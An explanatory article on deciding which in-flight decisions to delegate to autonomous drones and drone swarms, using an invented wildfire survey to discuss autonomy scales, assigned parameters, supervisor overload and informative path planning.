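# How much to delegate to autonomous drones and drone swarms

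## What autonomous drones and drone swarms are

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. It is autonomous to the extent that its software makes decisions in flight that a pilot would otherwise make, such as which way to go round a hill, which patch of ground to photograph again or when to turn back for a fresh battery. A drone swarm is a group of drones that people command as one unit and that adjust to one another by sharing data or sensing each other directly. Drones already do routine work on wildfires. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) describes US federal agencies using them to map fires, find hotspots and ignite burns.

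Anyone who buys, approves or supervises an autonomous drone or drone swarm has to decide how much to delegate to it. Delegating means authorizing it to make a specified decision without prior approval from a person.

### The parts of a drone

The autopilot is a small computer that keeps the aircraft stable. Many times a second, it reads gyroscopes and accelerometers, compares the aircraft's tilt and motion with their target values, and changes the motor speeds to correct any difference. An autopilot can also hold a position or fly through a list of positions, but it does not assess whether those positions are worth visiting.

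Drones find their position mostly through GPS and similar satellite systems. A receiver on the drone times the signals from several satellites and calculates its position, usually to within a few metres. A ground station at a known spot can measure the error in the signals and broadcast a correction, which improves the accuracy to within centimetres. The signals are very faint when they arrive, so a steep valley can block them and a small jammer can drown them out.

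A drone flies with the help of gyroscopes, a barometer for measuring height, a compass, and perhaps a camera or laser rangefinder for detecting obstacles. It also carries sensors to collect the information it was sent to gather. Over a wildfire, these would typically be an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, which can detect heat through smoke.

Many drones carry a second, more powerful computer beside the autopilot. This computer runs the programs that recognise a fire in an image or work out a route, and it sends the resulting positions to the autopilot. When people say a drone "decided" something, they usually mean that a program on this computer picked one of several options.

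The data link is the radio connection between drones, or between drones and the ground. Commands and status reports use little of its capacity, but video uses a lot, and drones on the same channel have to share it. On the ground, the link connects to the ground control station, the computer and radio that people use to send commands and see what the drones are doing. The station can be as small as a tablet. KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026) describes firefighters in Aspen, Colorado, huddled around an iPad while a volunteer controlled a drone about 10 by 12 feet. A supervisor who cannot see the aircraft depends on the station's screen, which shows only what the link delivers.

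### Remote control, pre-programmed flight and delegation

Under remote control, a person steers the drone throughout the flight, and the autopilot converts stick movements into motor speeds. In pre-programmed flight, a person chooses the whole route before take-off, as a list of positions and heights. The drone can follow the list without a communication link, but it will keep to the list even if it passes a new fire. With delegated decision-making, people set a goal and some limits, and software chooses the actions during the flight using data from the sensors and the other drones. These limits, called the assigned parameters, are the area, height and time allowed, the sensors the drone may use, and the recipients to whom it may send data.

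A pre-programmed flight differs from a delegated one in when a person or machine chose what the drone would do, and on what information. The two look the same from the ground, since nobody is touching the controls in either.

Most real systems mix the three. Seneca, a Californian company, designed the Aspen drones to work in a swarm, and five of them can carry 500 to 1,000 gallons of finished firefighting foam. The fire department's deputy chief wants to send them to remote lightning strikes before crews arrive, so people would still choose the fire. Aiming is delegated to the drone, which, according to KJZZ, uses its own sensors and software to calculate distance and wind speed and release the water or retardant at a particular angle and speed. The label "autonomous" is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which decisions it covers. It is still unclear how well the aiming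 works. Crews have used the drones only on prescribed burns in California, with help from Seneca's staff, and Joe Stutler, a firefighter of nearly 60 years' experience with no tie to the project, told the station that he had not seen any results.

### Four things that people call swarms

Press reports use "swarm" for almost any large number of drones in the air together. At least four different arrangements hide under the word.

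The simplest way to fly several drones is to give each its own pilot or route, so that only the people coordinate with each other. In a light show, software coordinates the drones before take-off by computing a timed path for each one and checking that no two paths come too close. During the show, each drone follows its own path on schedule, and its neighbours do not move aside if it drifts.

In a centrally planned group, a computer collects reports from all the aircraft, plans for the whole group and sends out orders. A wildfire trial near Nîmes in France came close to this. Military Aerospace's *Airbus links aircraft, drones, and AI for networked wildfire response* (2026) describes four drones working with crewed aircraft over a private mobile network. Drones and a light aircraft streamed images to processing nodes connected to a mobile command centre. Software combined the images with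 satellite pictures, terrain, wind and the positions of ground crews to calculate flight paths and release points. It then sent these to a helicopter and to a plane standing in for a water bomber.

In a mutually adjusting group, each drone applies rules to what it senses of the others or to the messages it receives from them. Together, these adjustments produce the group's shape and movement. Engineers call this emergent behaviour because no single drone's instructions specify it.

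Two faults separate the four arrangements better than any definition. The table gives the typical case, though products differ.

| Arrangement | One drone drops out | The ground station goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet flown one by one | A gap remains until a person sends another drone | Piloted drones fall back on a preset action, such as landing |
| Light show | The picture has a hole and the rest fly on | Drones can continue on their stored paths |
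| Centrally planned group | The computer shares out the missing drone's work | Drones finish their last orders and get no new ones |
| Mutually adjusting group | Neighbours spread out to cover the gap | The group goes on adjusting |

A centrally planned group counts as a swarm in the strict sense if the plan changes during the flight in response to what the drones report, because they then adjust to one another through the central planner. A drone light show is a swarm only in the looser sense. Designers can coordinate drones centrally or have them coordinate among themselves, and both options have drawbacks.

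### From flocking rules to field trials

The best-known rules for mutual adjustment come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path, a method he judged tedious, prone to error and hard to edit afterwards. He gave every simulated bird, or "boid", three rules in order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
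2. Match the velocity of nearby flockmates, meaning both heading and speed.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

Two birds flying in the same direction at the same speed are unlikely to collide soon, so the second rule, matching velocity, prevents most of the collisions that the first rule would otherwise have to handle. No part of the program describes the flock as a whole.

Reynolds also ran into two difficulties that drone engineers would meet again. First, the computation grew with the square of the flock's size, so ten times as many boids needed roughly a hundred times the calculation. He suspected that real birds avoid this by attending closely to only two or three neighbours. Second, he could not tell from the rules how a given run would go. He found this charming until a deadline approached and the birds still would not fly where he wanted them ("these darn boids seem to have a mind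 of their own!"), though as an animator he could at least run the scene again.

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones named Perdix over China Lake, California. The US Department of Defense reported that the drones made decisions collectively, flew in adaptive formations and showed "self-healing". William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, said they were "not pre-programmed synchronized individuals", as the drones in a light show are. He said the swarm had no leader and could adapt to drones joining or leaving. Every Perdix communicated with every other, making 5,253 pairs among the 103 drones, whereas a bird in a flock watches only two or three neighbours.

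People still chose the task. FlightGlobal reported that an operator ordered the mission and could predict the swarming behaviour, even though individual drones might change direction. Both accounts rely on the Pentagon's description of its own test, and the announcement gave no figures for how often the collective behaviours worked.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then spent four years on OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. In *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021), programme manager Timothy Chung says OFFSET was needed because many robots still required one soldier each, and methods learned from controlling five do not scale to a hundred.

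The programme's last field experiment took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) puts the total at more than 300 platforms. That figure combines two contractors' robots, though people often repeat it as if it were one swarm. According to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, and one Northrop Grumman user controlled 174 platforms.

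Delegation made those ratios possible. A Raytheon user could tell the swarm to map a building, and the system would pick the best or closest vehicle with no further human input. The people in charge were the contractors' specialists. A DARPA support contractor told Steinquest that the next step was to train a soldier to command the swarm in place of "our engineer". The experiment is therefore good evidence that one expert can set more than a hundred robots to work on a prepared site, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary operator could do in difficult conditions.

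The military example from 2026 is far smaller than the swarm of 103. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, reported that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. An Army brigadier reserved the term "true swarms" for robots "commanded as collaborative groups". The smaller swarm isn't necessarily a step backwards, because Army operators used it for weeks and the number of drones doesn't show how much they decided or how reliably.

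A civil test in Alaska the same summer was harsher. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* follows the finals of a competition for autonomous firefighting systems. During an eight-hour trial, each system had 10 minutes to find and put out a fire hidden somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres, with no pilot, and had to ignore a decoy barbecue or campfire. Of the 29 teams that qualified at the start, three were left when the finals began. One of them, the defence company Anduril, failed to detect either of its first two test fires. Mouallem describes it struggling to make its machines agree about what they were seeing, a problem that flying well together does not solve.

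No team won the grand prize, but the judges rewarded partial successes. T&D World's *XPRIZE and PG&E Award $3.5 Million to Teams* lists an award to AURA Foresight for autonomous detection within the 10-minute limit. The University of Sheffield, one of AURA's partners, describes the team's system as distributed sensing over large areas with camera-guided robot swarms.

### An illustrative wildfire survey

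Imagine a fire service that sends a swarm to survey a burning area. The case is invented and so are its numbers:

- 20 drones survey 100 square kilometres, or 5 square kilometres each if they share the ground equally.
- Each drone's camera produces 20 megabits of data per second (Mbit/s).
- All the drones share one link to the ground, which carries 10 Mbit/s.
- One supervisor is on duty.

Together the cameras produce 400 Mbit/s, forty times what the link can carry, and even one camera's full stream would exceed the link's capacity. An hour of flying yields 180 gigabytes of images, which would take 40 hours to send, and by then the fire would have moved. A better radio would not solve the problem, because an hour of flying also produces 20 hours of video. A supervisor who divided an hour equally among the drones would have three minutes for each.

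A person or program has to leave most of the data on the drones and let most of the choices go unreviewed. Drones that decide on board can act faster and keep making decisions when they lose their link, but people see and can correct fewer of those decisions.

Suppose a drone crosses a ridge and its thermal camera detects a warm patch outside the mapped edge of the fire. If the drone needs permission to go closer, it must first send a picture. At 0.5 Mbit/s, its equal share of the link, a 5-megabyte image takes 80 seconds to send. The supervisor then has to notice the image among reports from 19 other drones, and the reply has to get back over a ridge that may block the radio. A program on board could order the detour in about a second, even without a radio link.

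The warm patch may turn out to be a rock heated by the afternoon sun. The drone has then wasted battery and left a stretch of real fire edge unphotographed. The supervisor had no chance to refuse the detour and learns of it from a bend in a line on the map. Because the drones adjust to one another, two or three neighbours may already have moved to cover the gap. Each neighbour moved correctly given the data it had received, but several drones are now out of place.

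## Deciding which decisions to give the drones

A drone that turns aside to look at a warm patch may waste a few minutes of battery. If the same drone follows the fire over a village, it flies over people and photographs their homes. A fire service could reasonably allow the detour and forbid the flight over the village, so it has to consider each decision separately rather than the drone's autonomy as a whole.

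### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers have nevertheless tried to put autonomy on a single scale, and the best-known one comes from underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control distant undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can divide a decision. Later authors usually give the ten levels in roughly this form:

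1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its program selects the event for reporting.
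10. It decides everything and takes no account of the person.

Up to level 5, nothing happens without the person's agreement. From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person. The scale therefore combines who chooses with who is told, and a fire service may want to decide these separately. For example, a drone could make every detour without asking and still report each one.

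*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For the warm patch, the drone acquires information by pointing its thermal camera and analyses it by working out whether the heat looks like fire. The choice is whether to turn aside, and the action is the flight. A cautious fire service might fully automate the other three functions but set the choice at level 5, so that the drone turns aside only if the supervisor approves.

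This gives the supervisor less control than it seems to, because the supervisor can approve only the detours that the analysis program proposes. If the program mistakes a smouldering stump for a sun-heated rock, it requests no detour and the supervisor has no decision to make. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and here someone who used to look for fires now checks a program's suggestions.

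### The dispute over a single number

US military programmes tried to turn the levels into development plans, with higher numbers as the goal. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of outside advisers told the Pentagon to abandon the levels. Its main argument was that a mission consists of many functions running at once. A drone can hold its height unsupervised while a person approves every change of route, so it is at two levels at once, and the division of work between drone and person may change between take-off, survey and return. The task force also thought that the levels drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator would work together. The resulting designs performed particular functions but coped poorly with unexpected events.

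The task force complained that the armed services made too little use of proven autonomous functions, such as automatic return to base when communications fail. Instead of levels of autonomy, it wanted designers to state which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, and to let this division vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person in charge.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, added that a single number cannot represent both meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is what a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness is what people allow it to do without help. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its competence warrants. The opposite error is under-reliance, and their example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because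 a failure would have been so costly. They also objected that it isn't always clear which of two actions counts as the higher level of autonomy, and that the levels are little help to a designer deciding what to build.

Sheridan himself came to agree with part of this, explaining that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the levels against Kaber, a researcher who had questioned their use in design. Wickens argued that a model of trade-offs built on the levels could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The trade-off, according to slides hosted by NASA, is that more automation brings greater benefits when it works but more trouble when it fails, because people have lost track of what is going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller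 trees fall harder. The remedy proposed in the slides is to show people what the automation is doing.

That prediction can be tested, and the critics of levels offer no alternative as definite. But Jamieson and Skraaning, who agree with much of Kaber's criticism, argue that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in real work.

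The levels are most useful for comparing two settings of the same decision. Moving detours from level 5 to level 7 frees the supervisor's time, but probably leaves the supervisor less ready when the heat detector goes wrong. A single level for the whole drone would have to average the decision about detours with the decision about whether to fly over the village, so it wouldn't help anyone make either decision.

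### What aviation regulators use

US and European regulators differ on whether to assume that automation will keep increasing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) sets out plans for drones up to 2030 without using numbered levels of automation. For more complex drone operations, it relies on the principles in the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025). According to The Air Current, Kathy Abbott, the agency's chief adviser on human factors in the cockpit, stressed that this document is a framework, not a roadmap, because it makes no assumption about how far or how fast automation will go. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does have a roadmap, in which it expects automation to increase steadily, with fully autonomous airliners some time after 2050.

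EASA sorts systems that use AI into four levels. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention at the time. EASA's proposed Level 3 guidance includes operations in which the human user is remote or not present, which would fit a drone behind a ridge with no radio link.

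Binding rules are at an earlier stage. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI was meant to prepare for AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2).

EASA's levels describe the relationship between an AI system and its user, so a fire service can apply them to one function at a time. If AI performs each function, a drone is at Level 1 when it recommends surveying the village, Level 2 when it makes a detour that the supervisor can cancel, and Level 3 when it makes a detour while out of radio contact. One drone could operate at all three levels in a single flight. Neither regulator's scheme sets out which decisions the fire service should hand over, and legal approval is a separate matter.

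### Working through the decisions

The fire service first lists the decisions that will come up in flight, describing each one specifically enough that two people would agree on whether a drone had made it. "Navigation" is too broad because it covers both a swerve and a flight over the village. "Leave the planned track to look at a heat source" is specific enough. The fire service then asks four questions about each decision.

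Whether to give drones a decision depends partly on how harmful an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. A needless detour leaves a gap that a later pass can fill. A collision destroys two drones, which may fall on someone. Nobody can recall a photograph of somebody's garden once it has gone to the wrong recipient.

Whether to give drones a decision depends partly on whether a person could receive the question, understand it and answer before the delay does harm. Suppose two drones are closing at 20 metres per second and detect each other at 30 metres. They have 1.5 seconds before they collide. On one drone's share of the link, even a 50-kilobyte thumbnail would take 0.8 seconds to reach the supervisor, leaving 0.7 seconds for the supervisor to look and reply and for the drones to turn. The drones therefore have to avoid each other by themselves, whichever avoidance method they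 use.

The drone can hold off on extending its survey over the village and photograph another stretch of the fire while the supervisor finds out whether the residents have left. A five-minute delay does little harm if the drone has other work, but a drone with a 30-minute battery would waste a sixth of its flight if it just circled.

Whether to delegate a decision to a drone depends partly on who has the relevant information. The drone has the latest thermal image, and the supervisor can phone the police about the evacuation. Neither can easily give the other all the information it has. The drone's advantage is greatest when the decision depends on what its sensors are detecting now, and the supervisor's is greatest when it depends on people, plans or promises.

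How much checking a decision needs depends partly on whether anyone would notice a mistake. People notice a crash, but if the program dismisses a fire as a warm rock, the fire may go unnoticed until it spreads, because no one looks at the images that the drone did not flag. Mistakes of this kind can continue for weeks, so a decision that looks harmless can need more checking than one whose mistakes are obvious. The fire service could have someone review a random sample of dismissed patches after each flight.

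The answers can conflict. An avoidance manoeuvre is dangerous to get wrong, but it has to happen too fast for a person to control, so people have to test the rule and set its limits beforehand. Other decisions are best not made in flight at all, by people or drones. For example, one camera produces 9 gigabytes an hour, so a 128-gigabyte card holds about 14 hours of images, and the drones don't need to delete any before they land.

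The table applies the questions to the invented survey.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Time before waiting does harm | Who knows most | Would anyone notice? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve to avoid another drone | Both may crash | 1.5 seconds | The two drones | Yes, at once | The drones, by a tested rule |
| Leave the track to look at a heat source | Lost battery, a gap to refill | About a minute | The drone | Only from its track on the map | The drone, within limits |
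| Turn home on low battery | Too late, it crashes; too early, it wastes time | A minute or two | The drone | A late return, yes; an early one, rarely | The drone; the supervisor may call it home earlier but not later |
| Delete images | Permanent loss | Hours | Nobody, until someone looks | No | Nobody during the flight |
| Extend the survey over the village | Danger and intrusion for residents | Several minutes | The supervisor | Probably, from complaints | The supervisor |
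| Tell ground crews that an area is clear | Crews may walk into fire | Several minutes | Drones and crews each know part | Perhaps too late | The supervisor, with the images |

Swarm designers also sort decisions by how quickly they must be made and where the information is. *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each drone makes urgent safety decisions on board, nearby computers coordinate a region, and a remote data centre plans the mission. In simulations of 15 drones searching for moving targets, averaged over 10,000 runs, this three-layer design found targets faster and more often than designs with one or two layers.

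The result supports putting decisions where the relevant information is, but the simulated area was only 100 by 100 metres, one ten-thousandth of the area in the wildfire survey. The simulation also compared only arrangements of computers, so the result doesn't show which decisions a person should keep.

### Writing the assigned parameters

Once the fire service has decided to delegate detours, it has to write down how far the delegation goes. "Investigate anything suspicious near the fire" sounds sensible and settles almost nothing, since a program needs numbers for "suspicious" and "near", and whoever supplies them is setting the policy. A usable version might read as follows, again with invented figures:

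- Hard limits: stay inside the survey area and at least 100 metres outside the village boundary. Fly between 60 and 110 metres above the ground. Go no more than 400 metres from the planned track. No more than three drones may be off their tracks at once.
- Preferences: choose heat sources beside unburned ground over those inside the burned area. Rejoin the track within two minutes where possible.
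- Ask the supervisor: if the heat source lies beyond a hard limit, or if three drones are already off their tracks.
- If no answer comes within 60 seconds: mark the place on the map and stay on the track.
- Expiry: at 15:00, or as soon as a crewed aircraft enters the area. Drones then rejoin their tracks and start no new detours.

A hard limit is one the drone must not trade for anything else, so it has to be something the drone can measure. The 100-metre margin round the village allows for errors in satellite positioning and for the distance a drone needs to turn. The limit of three drones off their tracks at once is harder to enforce, because a drone that has lost contact with the others cannot count how many are off theirs. It should then assume that three already are.

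Hard limits can also clash. Smoke may cut off a drone on the far side of the village when it has only enough battery to fly straight home over the houses. If every limit is absolute, the software has no permitted action, and what happens next depends on details that nobody reviewed. Whoever writes the limits can prevent this by ranking them or by naming a field where the drone may land.

A drone can set aside one preference to satisfy another. For example, it may exceed its preferred two minutes to finish photographing an active flame. If exceeding two minutes would ever be unacceptable, that time should be a hard limit.

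The trigger for asking a person should be something the drone can detect. "Ask when unsure" works only if the program's confidence estimates are reliable, and a program can mistake a sun-heated rock for fire and still report high confidence. Distance, height and the number of drones off their tracks are safer triggers. The wording of the question matters too. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* is a design concept in which automation that needs help presents information at the level at which the person is working, and at a time that suits what they are doing. A supervisor thinking about the whole fire could then read "possible new fire 300 metres past the boundary, two minutes to check" instead of interpreting a grid of temperatures.

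The default determines what a drone does when its supervisor doesn't answer. At level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the drone acts only if the supervisor approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the supervisor vetoes in time. Silence can safely count as approval for a short detour, but not for a flight over the village. The difference matters more when the link is broken, because a supervisor who never receives the question has no chance to veto. Where silence counts as approval, the countdown should start only after the ground station has confirmed that it displayed the question.

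An expiry prevents a permission given yesterday from applying to today's fire. The permission can end at a set time or when a specified event occurs, and the instructions must cover what a drone does if it is halfway through the permitted action at that point. For example, a drone with a supervisor's approval to cross the village for 20 minutes needs a rule for leaving if it is still there when the time runs out.

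### Asking too little and asking too much

Suppose a drone is instructed only to "map the fire and its surroundings", and the wind carries the smoke towards the village. The drone may treat the houses as surroundings and photograph them without breaking any rule. The operator doesn't realise the instruction allowed this until a resident complains. Even if the drone flies perfectly, this is over-trust in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense, because nobody had checked that it could distinguish a village from a hillside.

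A fire service that has been through this may respond by requiring approval for everything. If each of the 20 drones sends one request every five minutes, the supervisor receives 240 an hour, or one every 15 seconds. That leaves no time to telephone anyone or compare an image with the map. When nearly every request turns out to be reasonable, the quickest way to keep up is to approve them all. The records will show that a person approved each detour, although in practice the drones are deciding.

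In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley describes a related problem, the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what matters and be able to take over. Her claim is about supervision in general and doesn't show how many requests it takes before supervisors start approving them without thinking. A fire service can check its own records for signs of this, such as approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the request. It can also include a few requests in training that a careful supervisor should refuse.

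When a supervisor gets too many requests, the remedy is usually to let the drones make the routine decisions themselves, within a set limit. If the supervisor has approved all 50 requests for detours of under 400 metres, the fire service might let the drones make such detours without asking. But hurried approvals are poor evidence that the detours were right, so someone should first check what the drones found. Even if all 50 were right, and future detours resemble them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At 240 detours an hour, that would be about 14 mistakes an hour. This may be tolerable when each mistake wastes two minutes of battery, but the same record would not justify letting the drones decide when to cross the village.

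## Letting drones choose what to observe

In the invented wildfire survey, each drone has 5 square kilometres to watch. That area divides into 500 cells of 100 by 100 metres, each roughly what the camera captures at once. At 10 metres per second, a drone crosses a cell in 10 seconds. With a 30-minute battery and five minutes kept for the flight home, it can photograph at most 150 cells per flight, so at least 350 go unseen. A person can choose the 150 before take-off, usually as a back-and-forth sweep over part of the area, or the fire service can let the drone choose them as it flies.

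Letting a drone choose what to observe usually means informative path planning, in which software chooses the route whose measurements are likely to reduce uncertainty the most. *Decision-Making-Based Path Planning for Autonomous UAVs* (Vivaldini, Pěnička and Saska, 2025) defines it as finding the path that gains the most information within limits such as time or energy. The software changes the route during the flight because each measurement changes the estimate of where another one would be useful.

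### From a probability map to a route

The software repeats six steps:

1. Keep a map that gives each cell a probability of containing fire.
2. Estimate how much a look at each cell would reduce the uncertainty.
3. Choose a route that gains as much as possible and leaves enough battery to return.
4. Fly the first stretch and take a measurement.
5. Update the map.
6. Plan again from the new position.

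Someone has to supply the first map. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves, 2026) describes how to plan searches for disaster victims and builds one example map from São Paulo's official flood-risk zones. For a fire, the map might combine the last known edge with wind, slope and the dryness of the vegetation.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a cell with probability *p* of fire, it is

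H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit when fire is as likely as not, and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a look is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

If 1,000 cells each have a 10 per cent chance of fire, 100 of them will contain fire on average. A detector that flags 90 per cent of cells with fire and 5 per cent of cells without it would then flag 90 of those 100 cells and 45 of the other 900. A flagged cell therefore has a 90 in 135 chance of containing fire, or 67 per cent. Of the 865 unflagged cells, 10 contain fire, or about 1.2 per cent.

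The cell starts with 0.47 bits of entropy. A miss lowers this to 0.09 bits, but a detection raises it to 0.92, because 67 per cent is closer to an even chance than 10 per cent was. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.20 bits, so the expected gain from one look is 0.27 bits. The expected gain from a second look is 0.55 bits after a detection but only 0.04 bits after a miss, so the planner tends to send the drone back after a detection and move it on after a miss.

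Entropy measures uncertainty, not the consequences of a fire, so an uncertain cell deep inside the burned area counts as much as an equally uncertain one beside the village. If the fire service cares more about some cells, it has to give them more weight. These weights set priorities for the whole flight, so a person should approve them along with the first map.

Choosing the route is the step that takes the most computing. A short-sighted planner takes whichever next move has the highest immediate value. A planner that looks ahead compares whole sequences of moves, which usually gives better routes but takes more computing. Vivaldini and colleagues point out that it can also do badly when its model of the area is wrong. Many systems compromise by planning a short sequence, flying only the first part and then replanning. *Active Informative Planning for UAV-based Weed Mapping using Discrete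 Gaussian Process Representations* (Swindell, Popović and Polvara, 2026) applies this approach to weeds in sugar beet fields. Its planner balances uncertainty against the travel required and a penalty for covering the same ground again.

### When smoke makes the detector worse

Suppose thick smoke cuts the detector's hit rate from 90 to 50 per cent, but the software still uses 90. The detector now misses 50 of the 100 fires in the 1,000 cells and correctly leaves 855 empty cells unflagged. The true chance of fire in an unflagged cell is therefore 50 in 905, about 5.5 per cent, but the map shows 1.2 per cent.

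If the planner ignores cells below 2 per cent, the drone wrongly stops looking after one miss. At the true hit rate, the probability would fall below 2 per cent only after three misses. That calculation also assumes that the looks are independent. Three looks through the same smoke are weaker evidence, since whatever hid the fire the first time will probably hide it again.

### The 63 per cent guarantee

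Comparing every possible set of 150 cells would take far too long. A greedy method instead chooses the most useful cell, then repeatedly adds the cell that contributes most beyond those already chosen. This method has a well-known performance guarantee if an extra measurement never reduces the total value and a cell adds less when the drone has already measured others.

Suppose the best set of five places would yield 10 bits. At least one of them must be worth 2 bits or more alone, so the first greedy choice yields at least 2 bits and leaves a shortfall of at most 8. Adding the best five would still make up that shortfall, so one of them must close at least a fifth of it, and the second greedy choice closes at least as much. The same applies to each later choice, so after five choices the shortfall is at most 10 × 0.8⁵, or 3.3 bits, and the greedy method has collected at least 67 per cent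 of the best total. For *k* places the guaranteed share is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ, which falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as *k* grows.

*Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (Crowley and Esnaola, 2024) proves that information gain meets both conditions for noisy sensors when the quantities measured follow a joint normal distribution. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Jakkala, Wakulicz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for its version of the problem, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better share than this in the worst case, under the standard assumption that P does not equal NP.

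The guarantee applies only when every place takes the same time to observe, but a drone's flight time depends on where it goes. Suppose a drone has 20 minutes of flight time. One cell worth 0.6 bits is 10 minutes away, and ten cells worth 0.27 bits each are close by, a minute apart. The greedy method sends the drone to the distant cell, and it returns with 0.6 bits, although it could have collected 2.7 bits from the nearby cells.

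Dividing each gain by the flying time fixes this case but fails in others. Suppose a single cell worth 0.27 bits is a minute away, and a cluster worth 2.5 bits in the opposite direction needs the full 20 minutes. The nearby cell gives slightly more per minute, so the drone goes there first, no longer has time for the cluster, and ends up with 11 per cent of the best total.

Jakkala and colleagues' method, GreedyCover, chooses the places first and then finds a short route through them. They acknowledge that choosing the fewest places may not give the shortest route, because two sets with the same number of places can be laid out very differently. A supplier who quotes a 63 per cent guarantee for a drone's route should therefore be able to say whether the proof covers the travel between places as well as the choice of places.

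### Sweeps, adaptive planners and learned policies

A fixed sweep is hard to beat when every patch of ground is equally promising, because uniform coverage is then the best path (*Bounomodes*, 2025). It is also easy to check, since the drone's track shows which ground it covered.

In simulations where some areas are more promising than others, sweeps do worse than routes that favor those areas. *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026) compares ways to map a hazard with the same kind of flight budget. A back-and-forth sweep beat a straight line, and a planner that used an initial probability map beat the sweep. In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), simulated drones looked for people who had fallen overboard, and the two sweep patterns had the lowest success rates in all wind conditions. The simulated detector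 never made errors, so the study couldn't show what happens when an adaptive drone flies over someone without detecting them.

Jakkala and colleagues tested GreedyCover on terrain elevation data, running each method ten times with 102 measuring places. GreedyCover planned in under a second and was as accurate as the best of the other methods. But they generated the test terrain from a statistical model and gave the planner that model's settings. A planner over a real fire has to estimate these settings from its own measurements, which they call an open problem.

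Dantas and colleagues' test is more useful to a buyer because they also gave their planner bad maps. Detection fell from 52.46 per cent with an exact map to 37.60 per cent with no prior map, and to 20.23 per cent with a strongly biased one. Random errors in the map reduced detection much less. A map that is consistently wrong in one direction, for example because it underestimates fire on shaded slopes, can therefore be worse than none. The simulation still makes adaptive search look better than it is, because it assumes that looking at a cell and finding nothing brings that cell's probability close to zero.

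Learned policies replace some of the explicit calculation with behaviour trained in simulation. *SearchWorld* (2026), which describes a system that searches for objects from the air, lists three recurring failures. The drone kept approaching an area behind tall structures without going round them, stopped at the wrong object of the right kind, or wavered between two unexplored directions. An engineer can look up the probability and travel cost that led an explicit planner to make a strange turn, but a learned policy may offer no comparable record. Jakkala and colleagues also note that it is still difficult to get learned policies to work in unfamiliar environments.

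Small design choices also change where an adaptive drone goes. Swindell and colleagues tested a planner on real weed maps from fields in Germany, without flying it there, and found that how they divided the map into cells affected both the exploration and its efficiency. A fire service that has approved a planner should test it again if the cell size changes.

On this evidence, a sweep is safer for the first pass over unfamiliar ground. An adaptive planner becomes worthwhile once someone has checked the map from that pass.

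### Storm flights with people choosing the targets

Severe storms are a hard field test for autonomous drones because they change within minutes. In *Field observation of tornadic supercells by multiple autonomous fixed-wing unmanned aircraft*, Frew, Argrow and colleagues (2020) flew up to three drones at once into different parts of supercells, the storms that produce the most violent tornadoes. The paper covers four storms sampled in four days. Meteorologists in a lead vehicle decided where to go, and software steered the aircraft. Each aircraft followed a vehicle on the ground at an offset that an operator could set, such as 100 metres ahead and 200 metres to the left. If an aircraft lost contact, it flew to the vehicle's last known position and circled.

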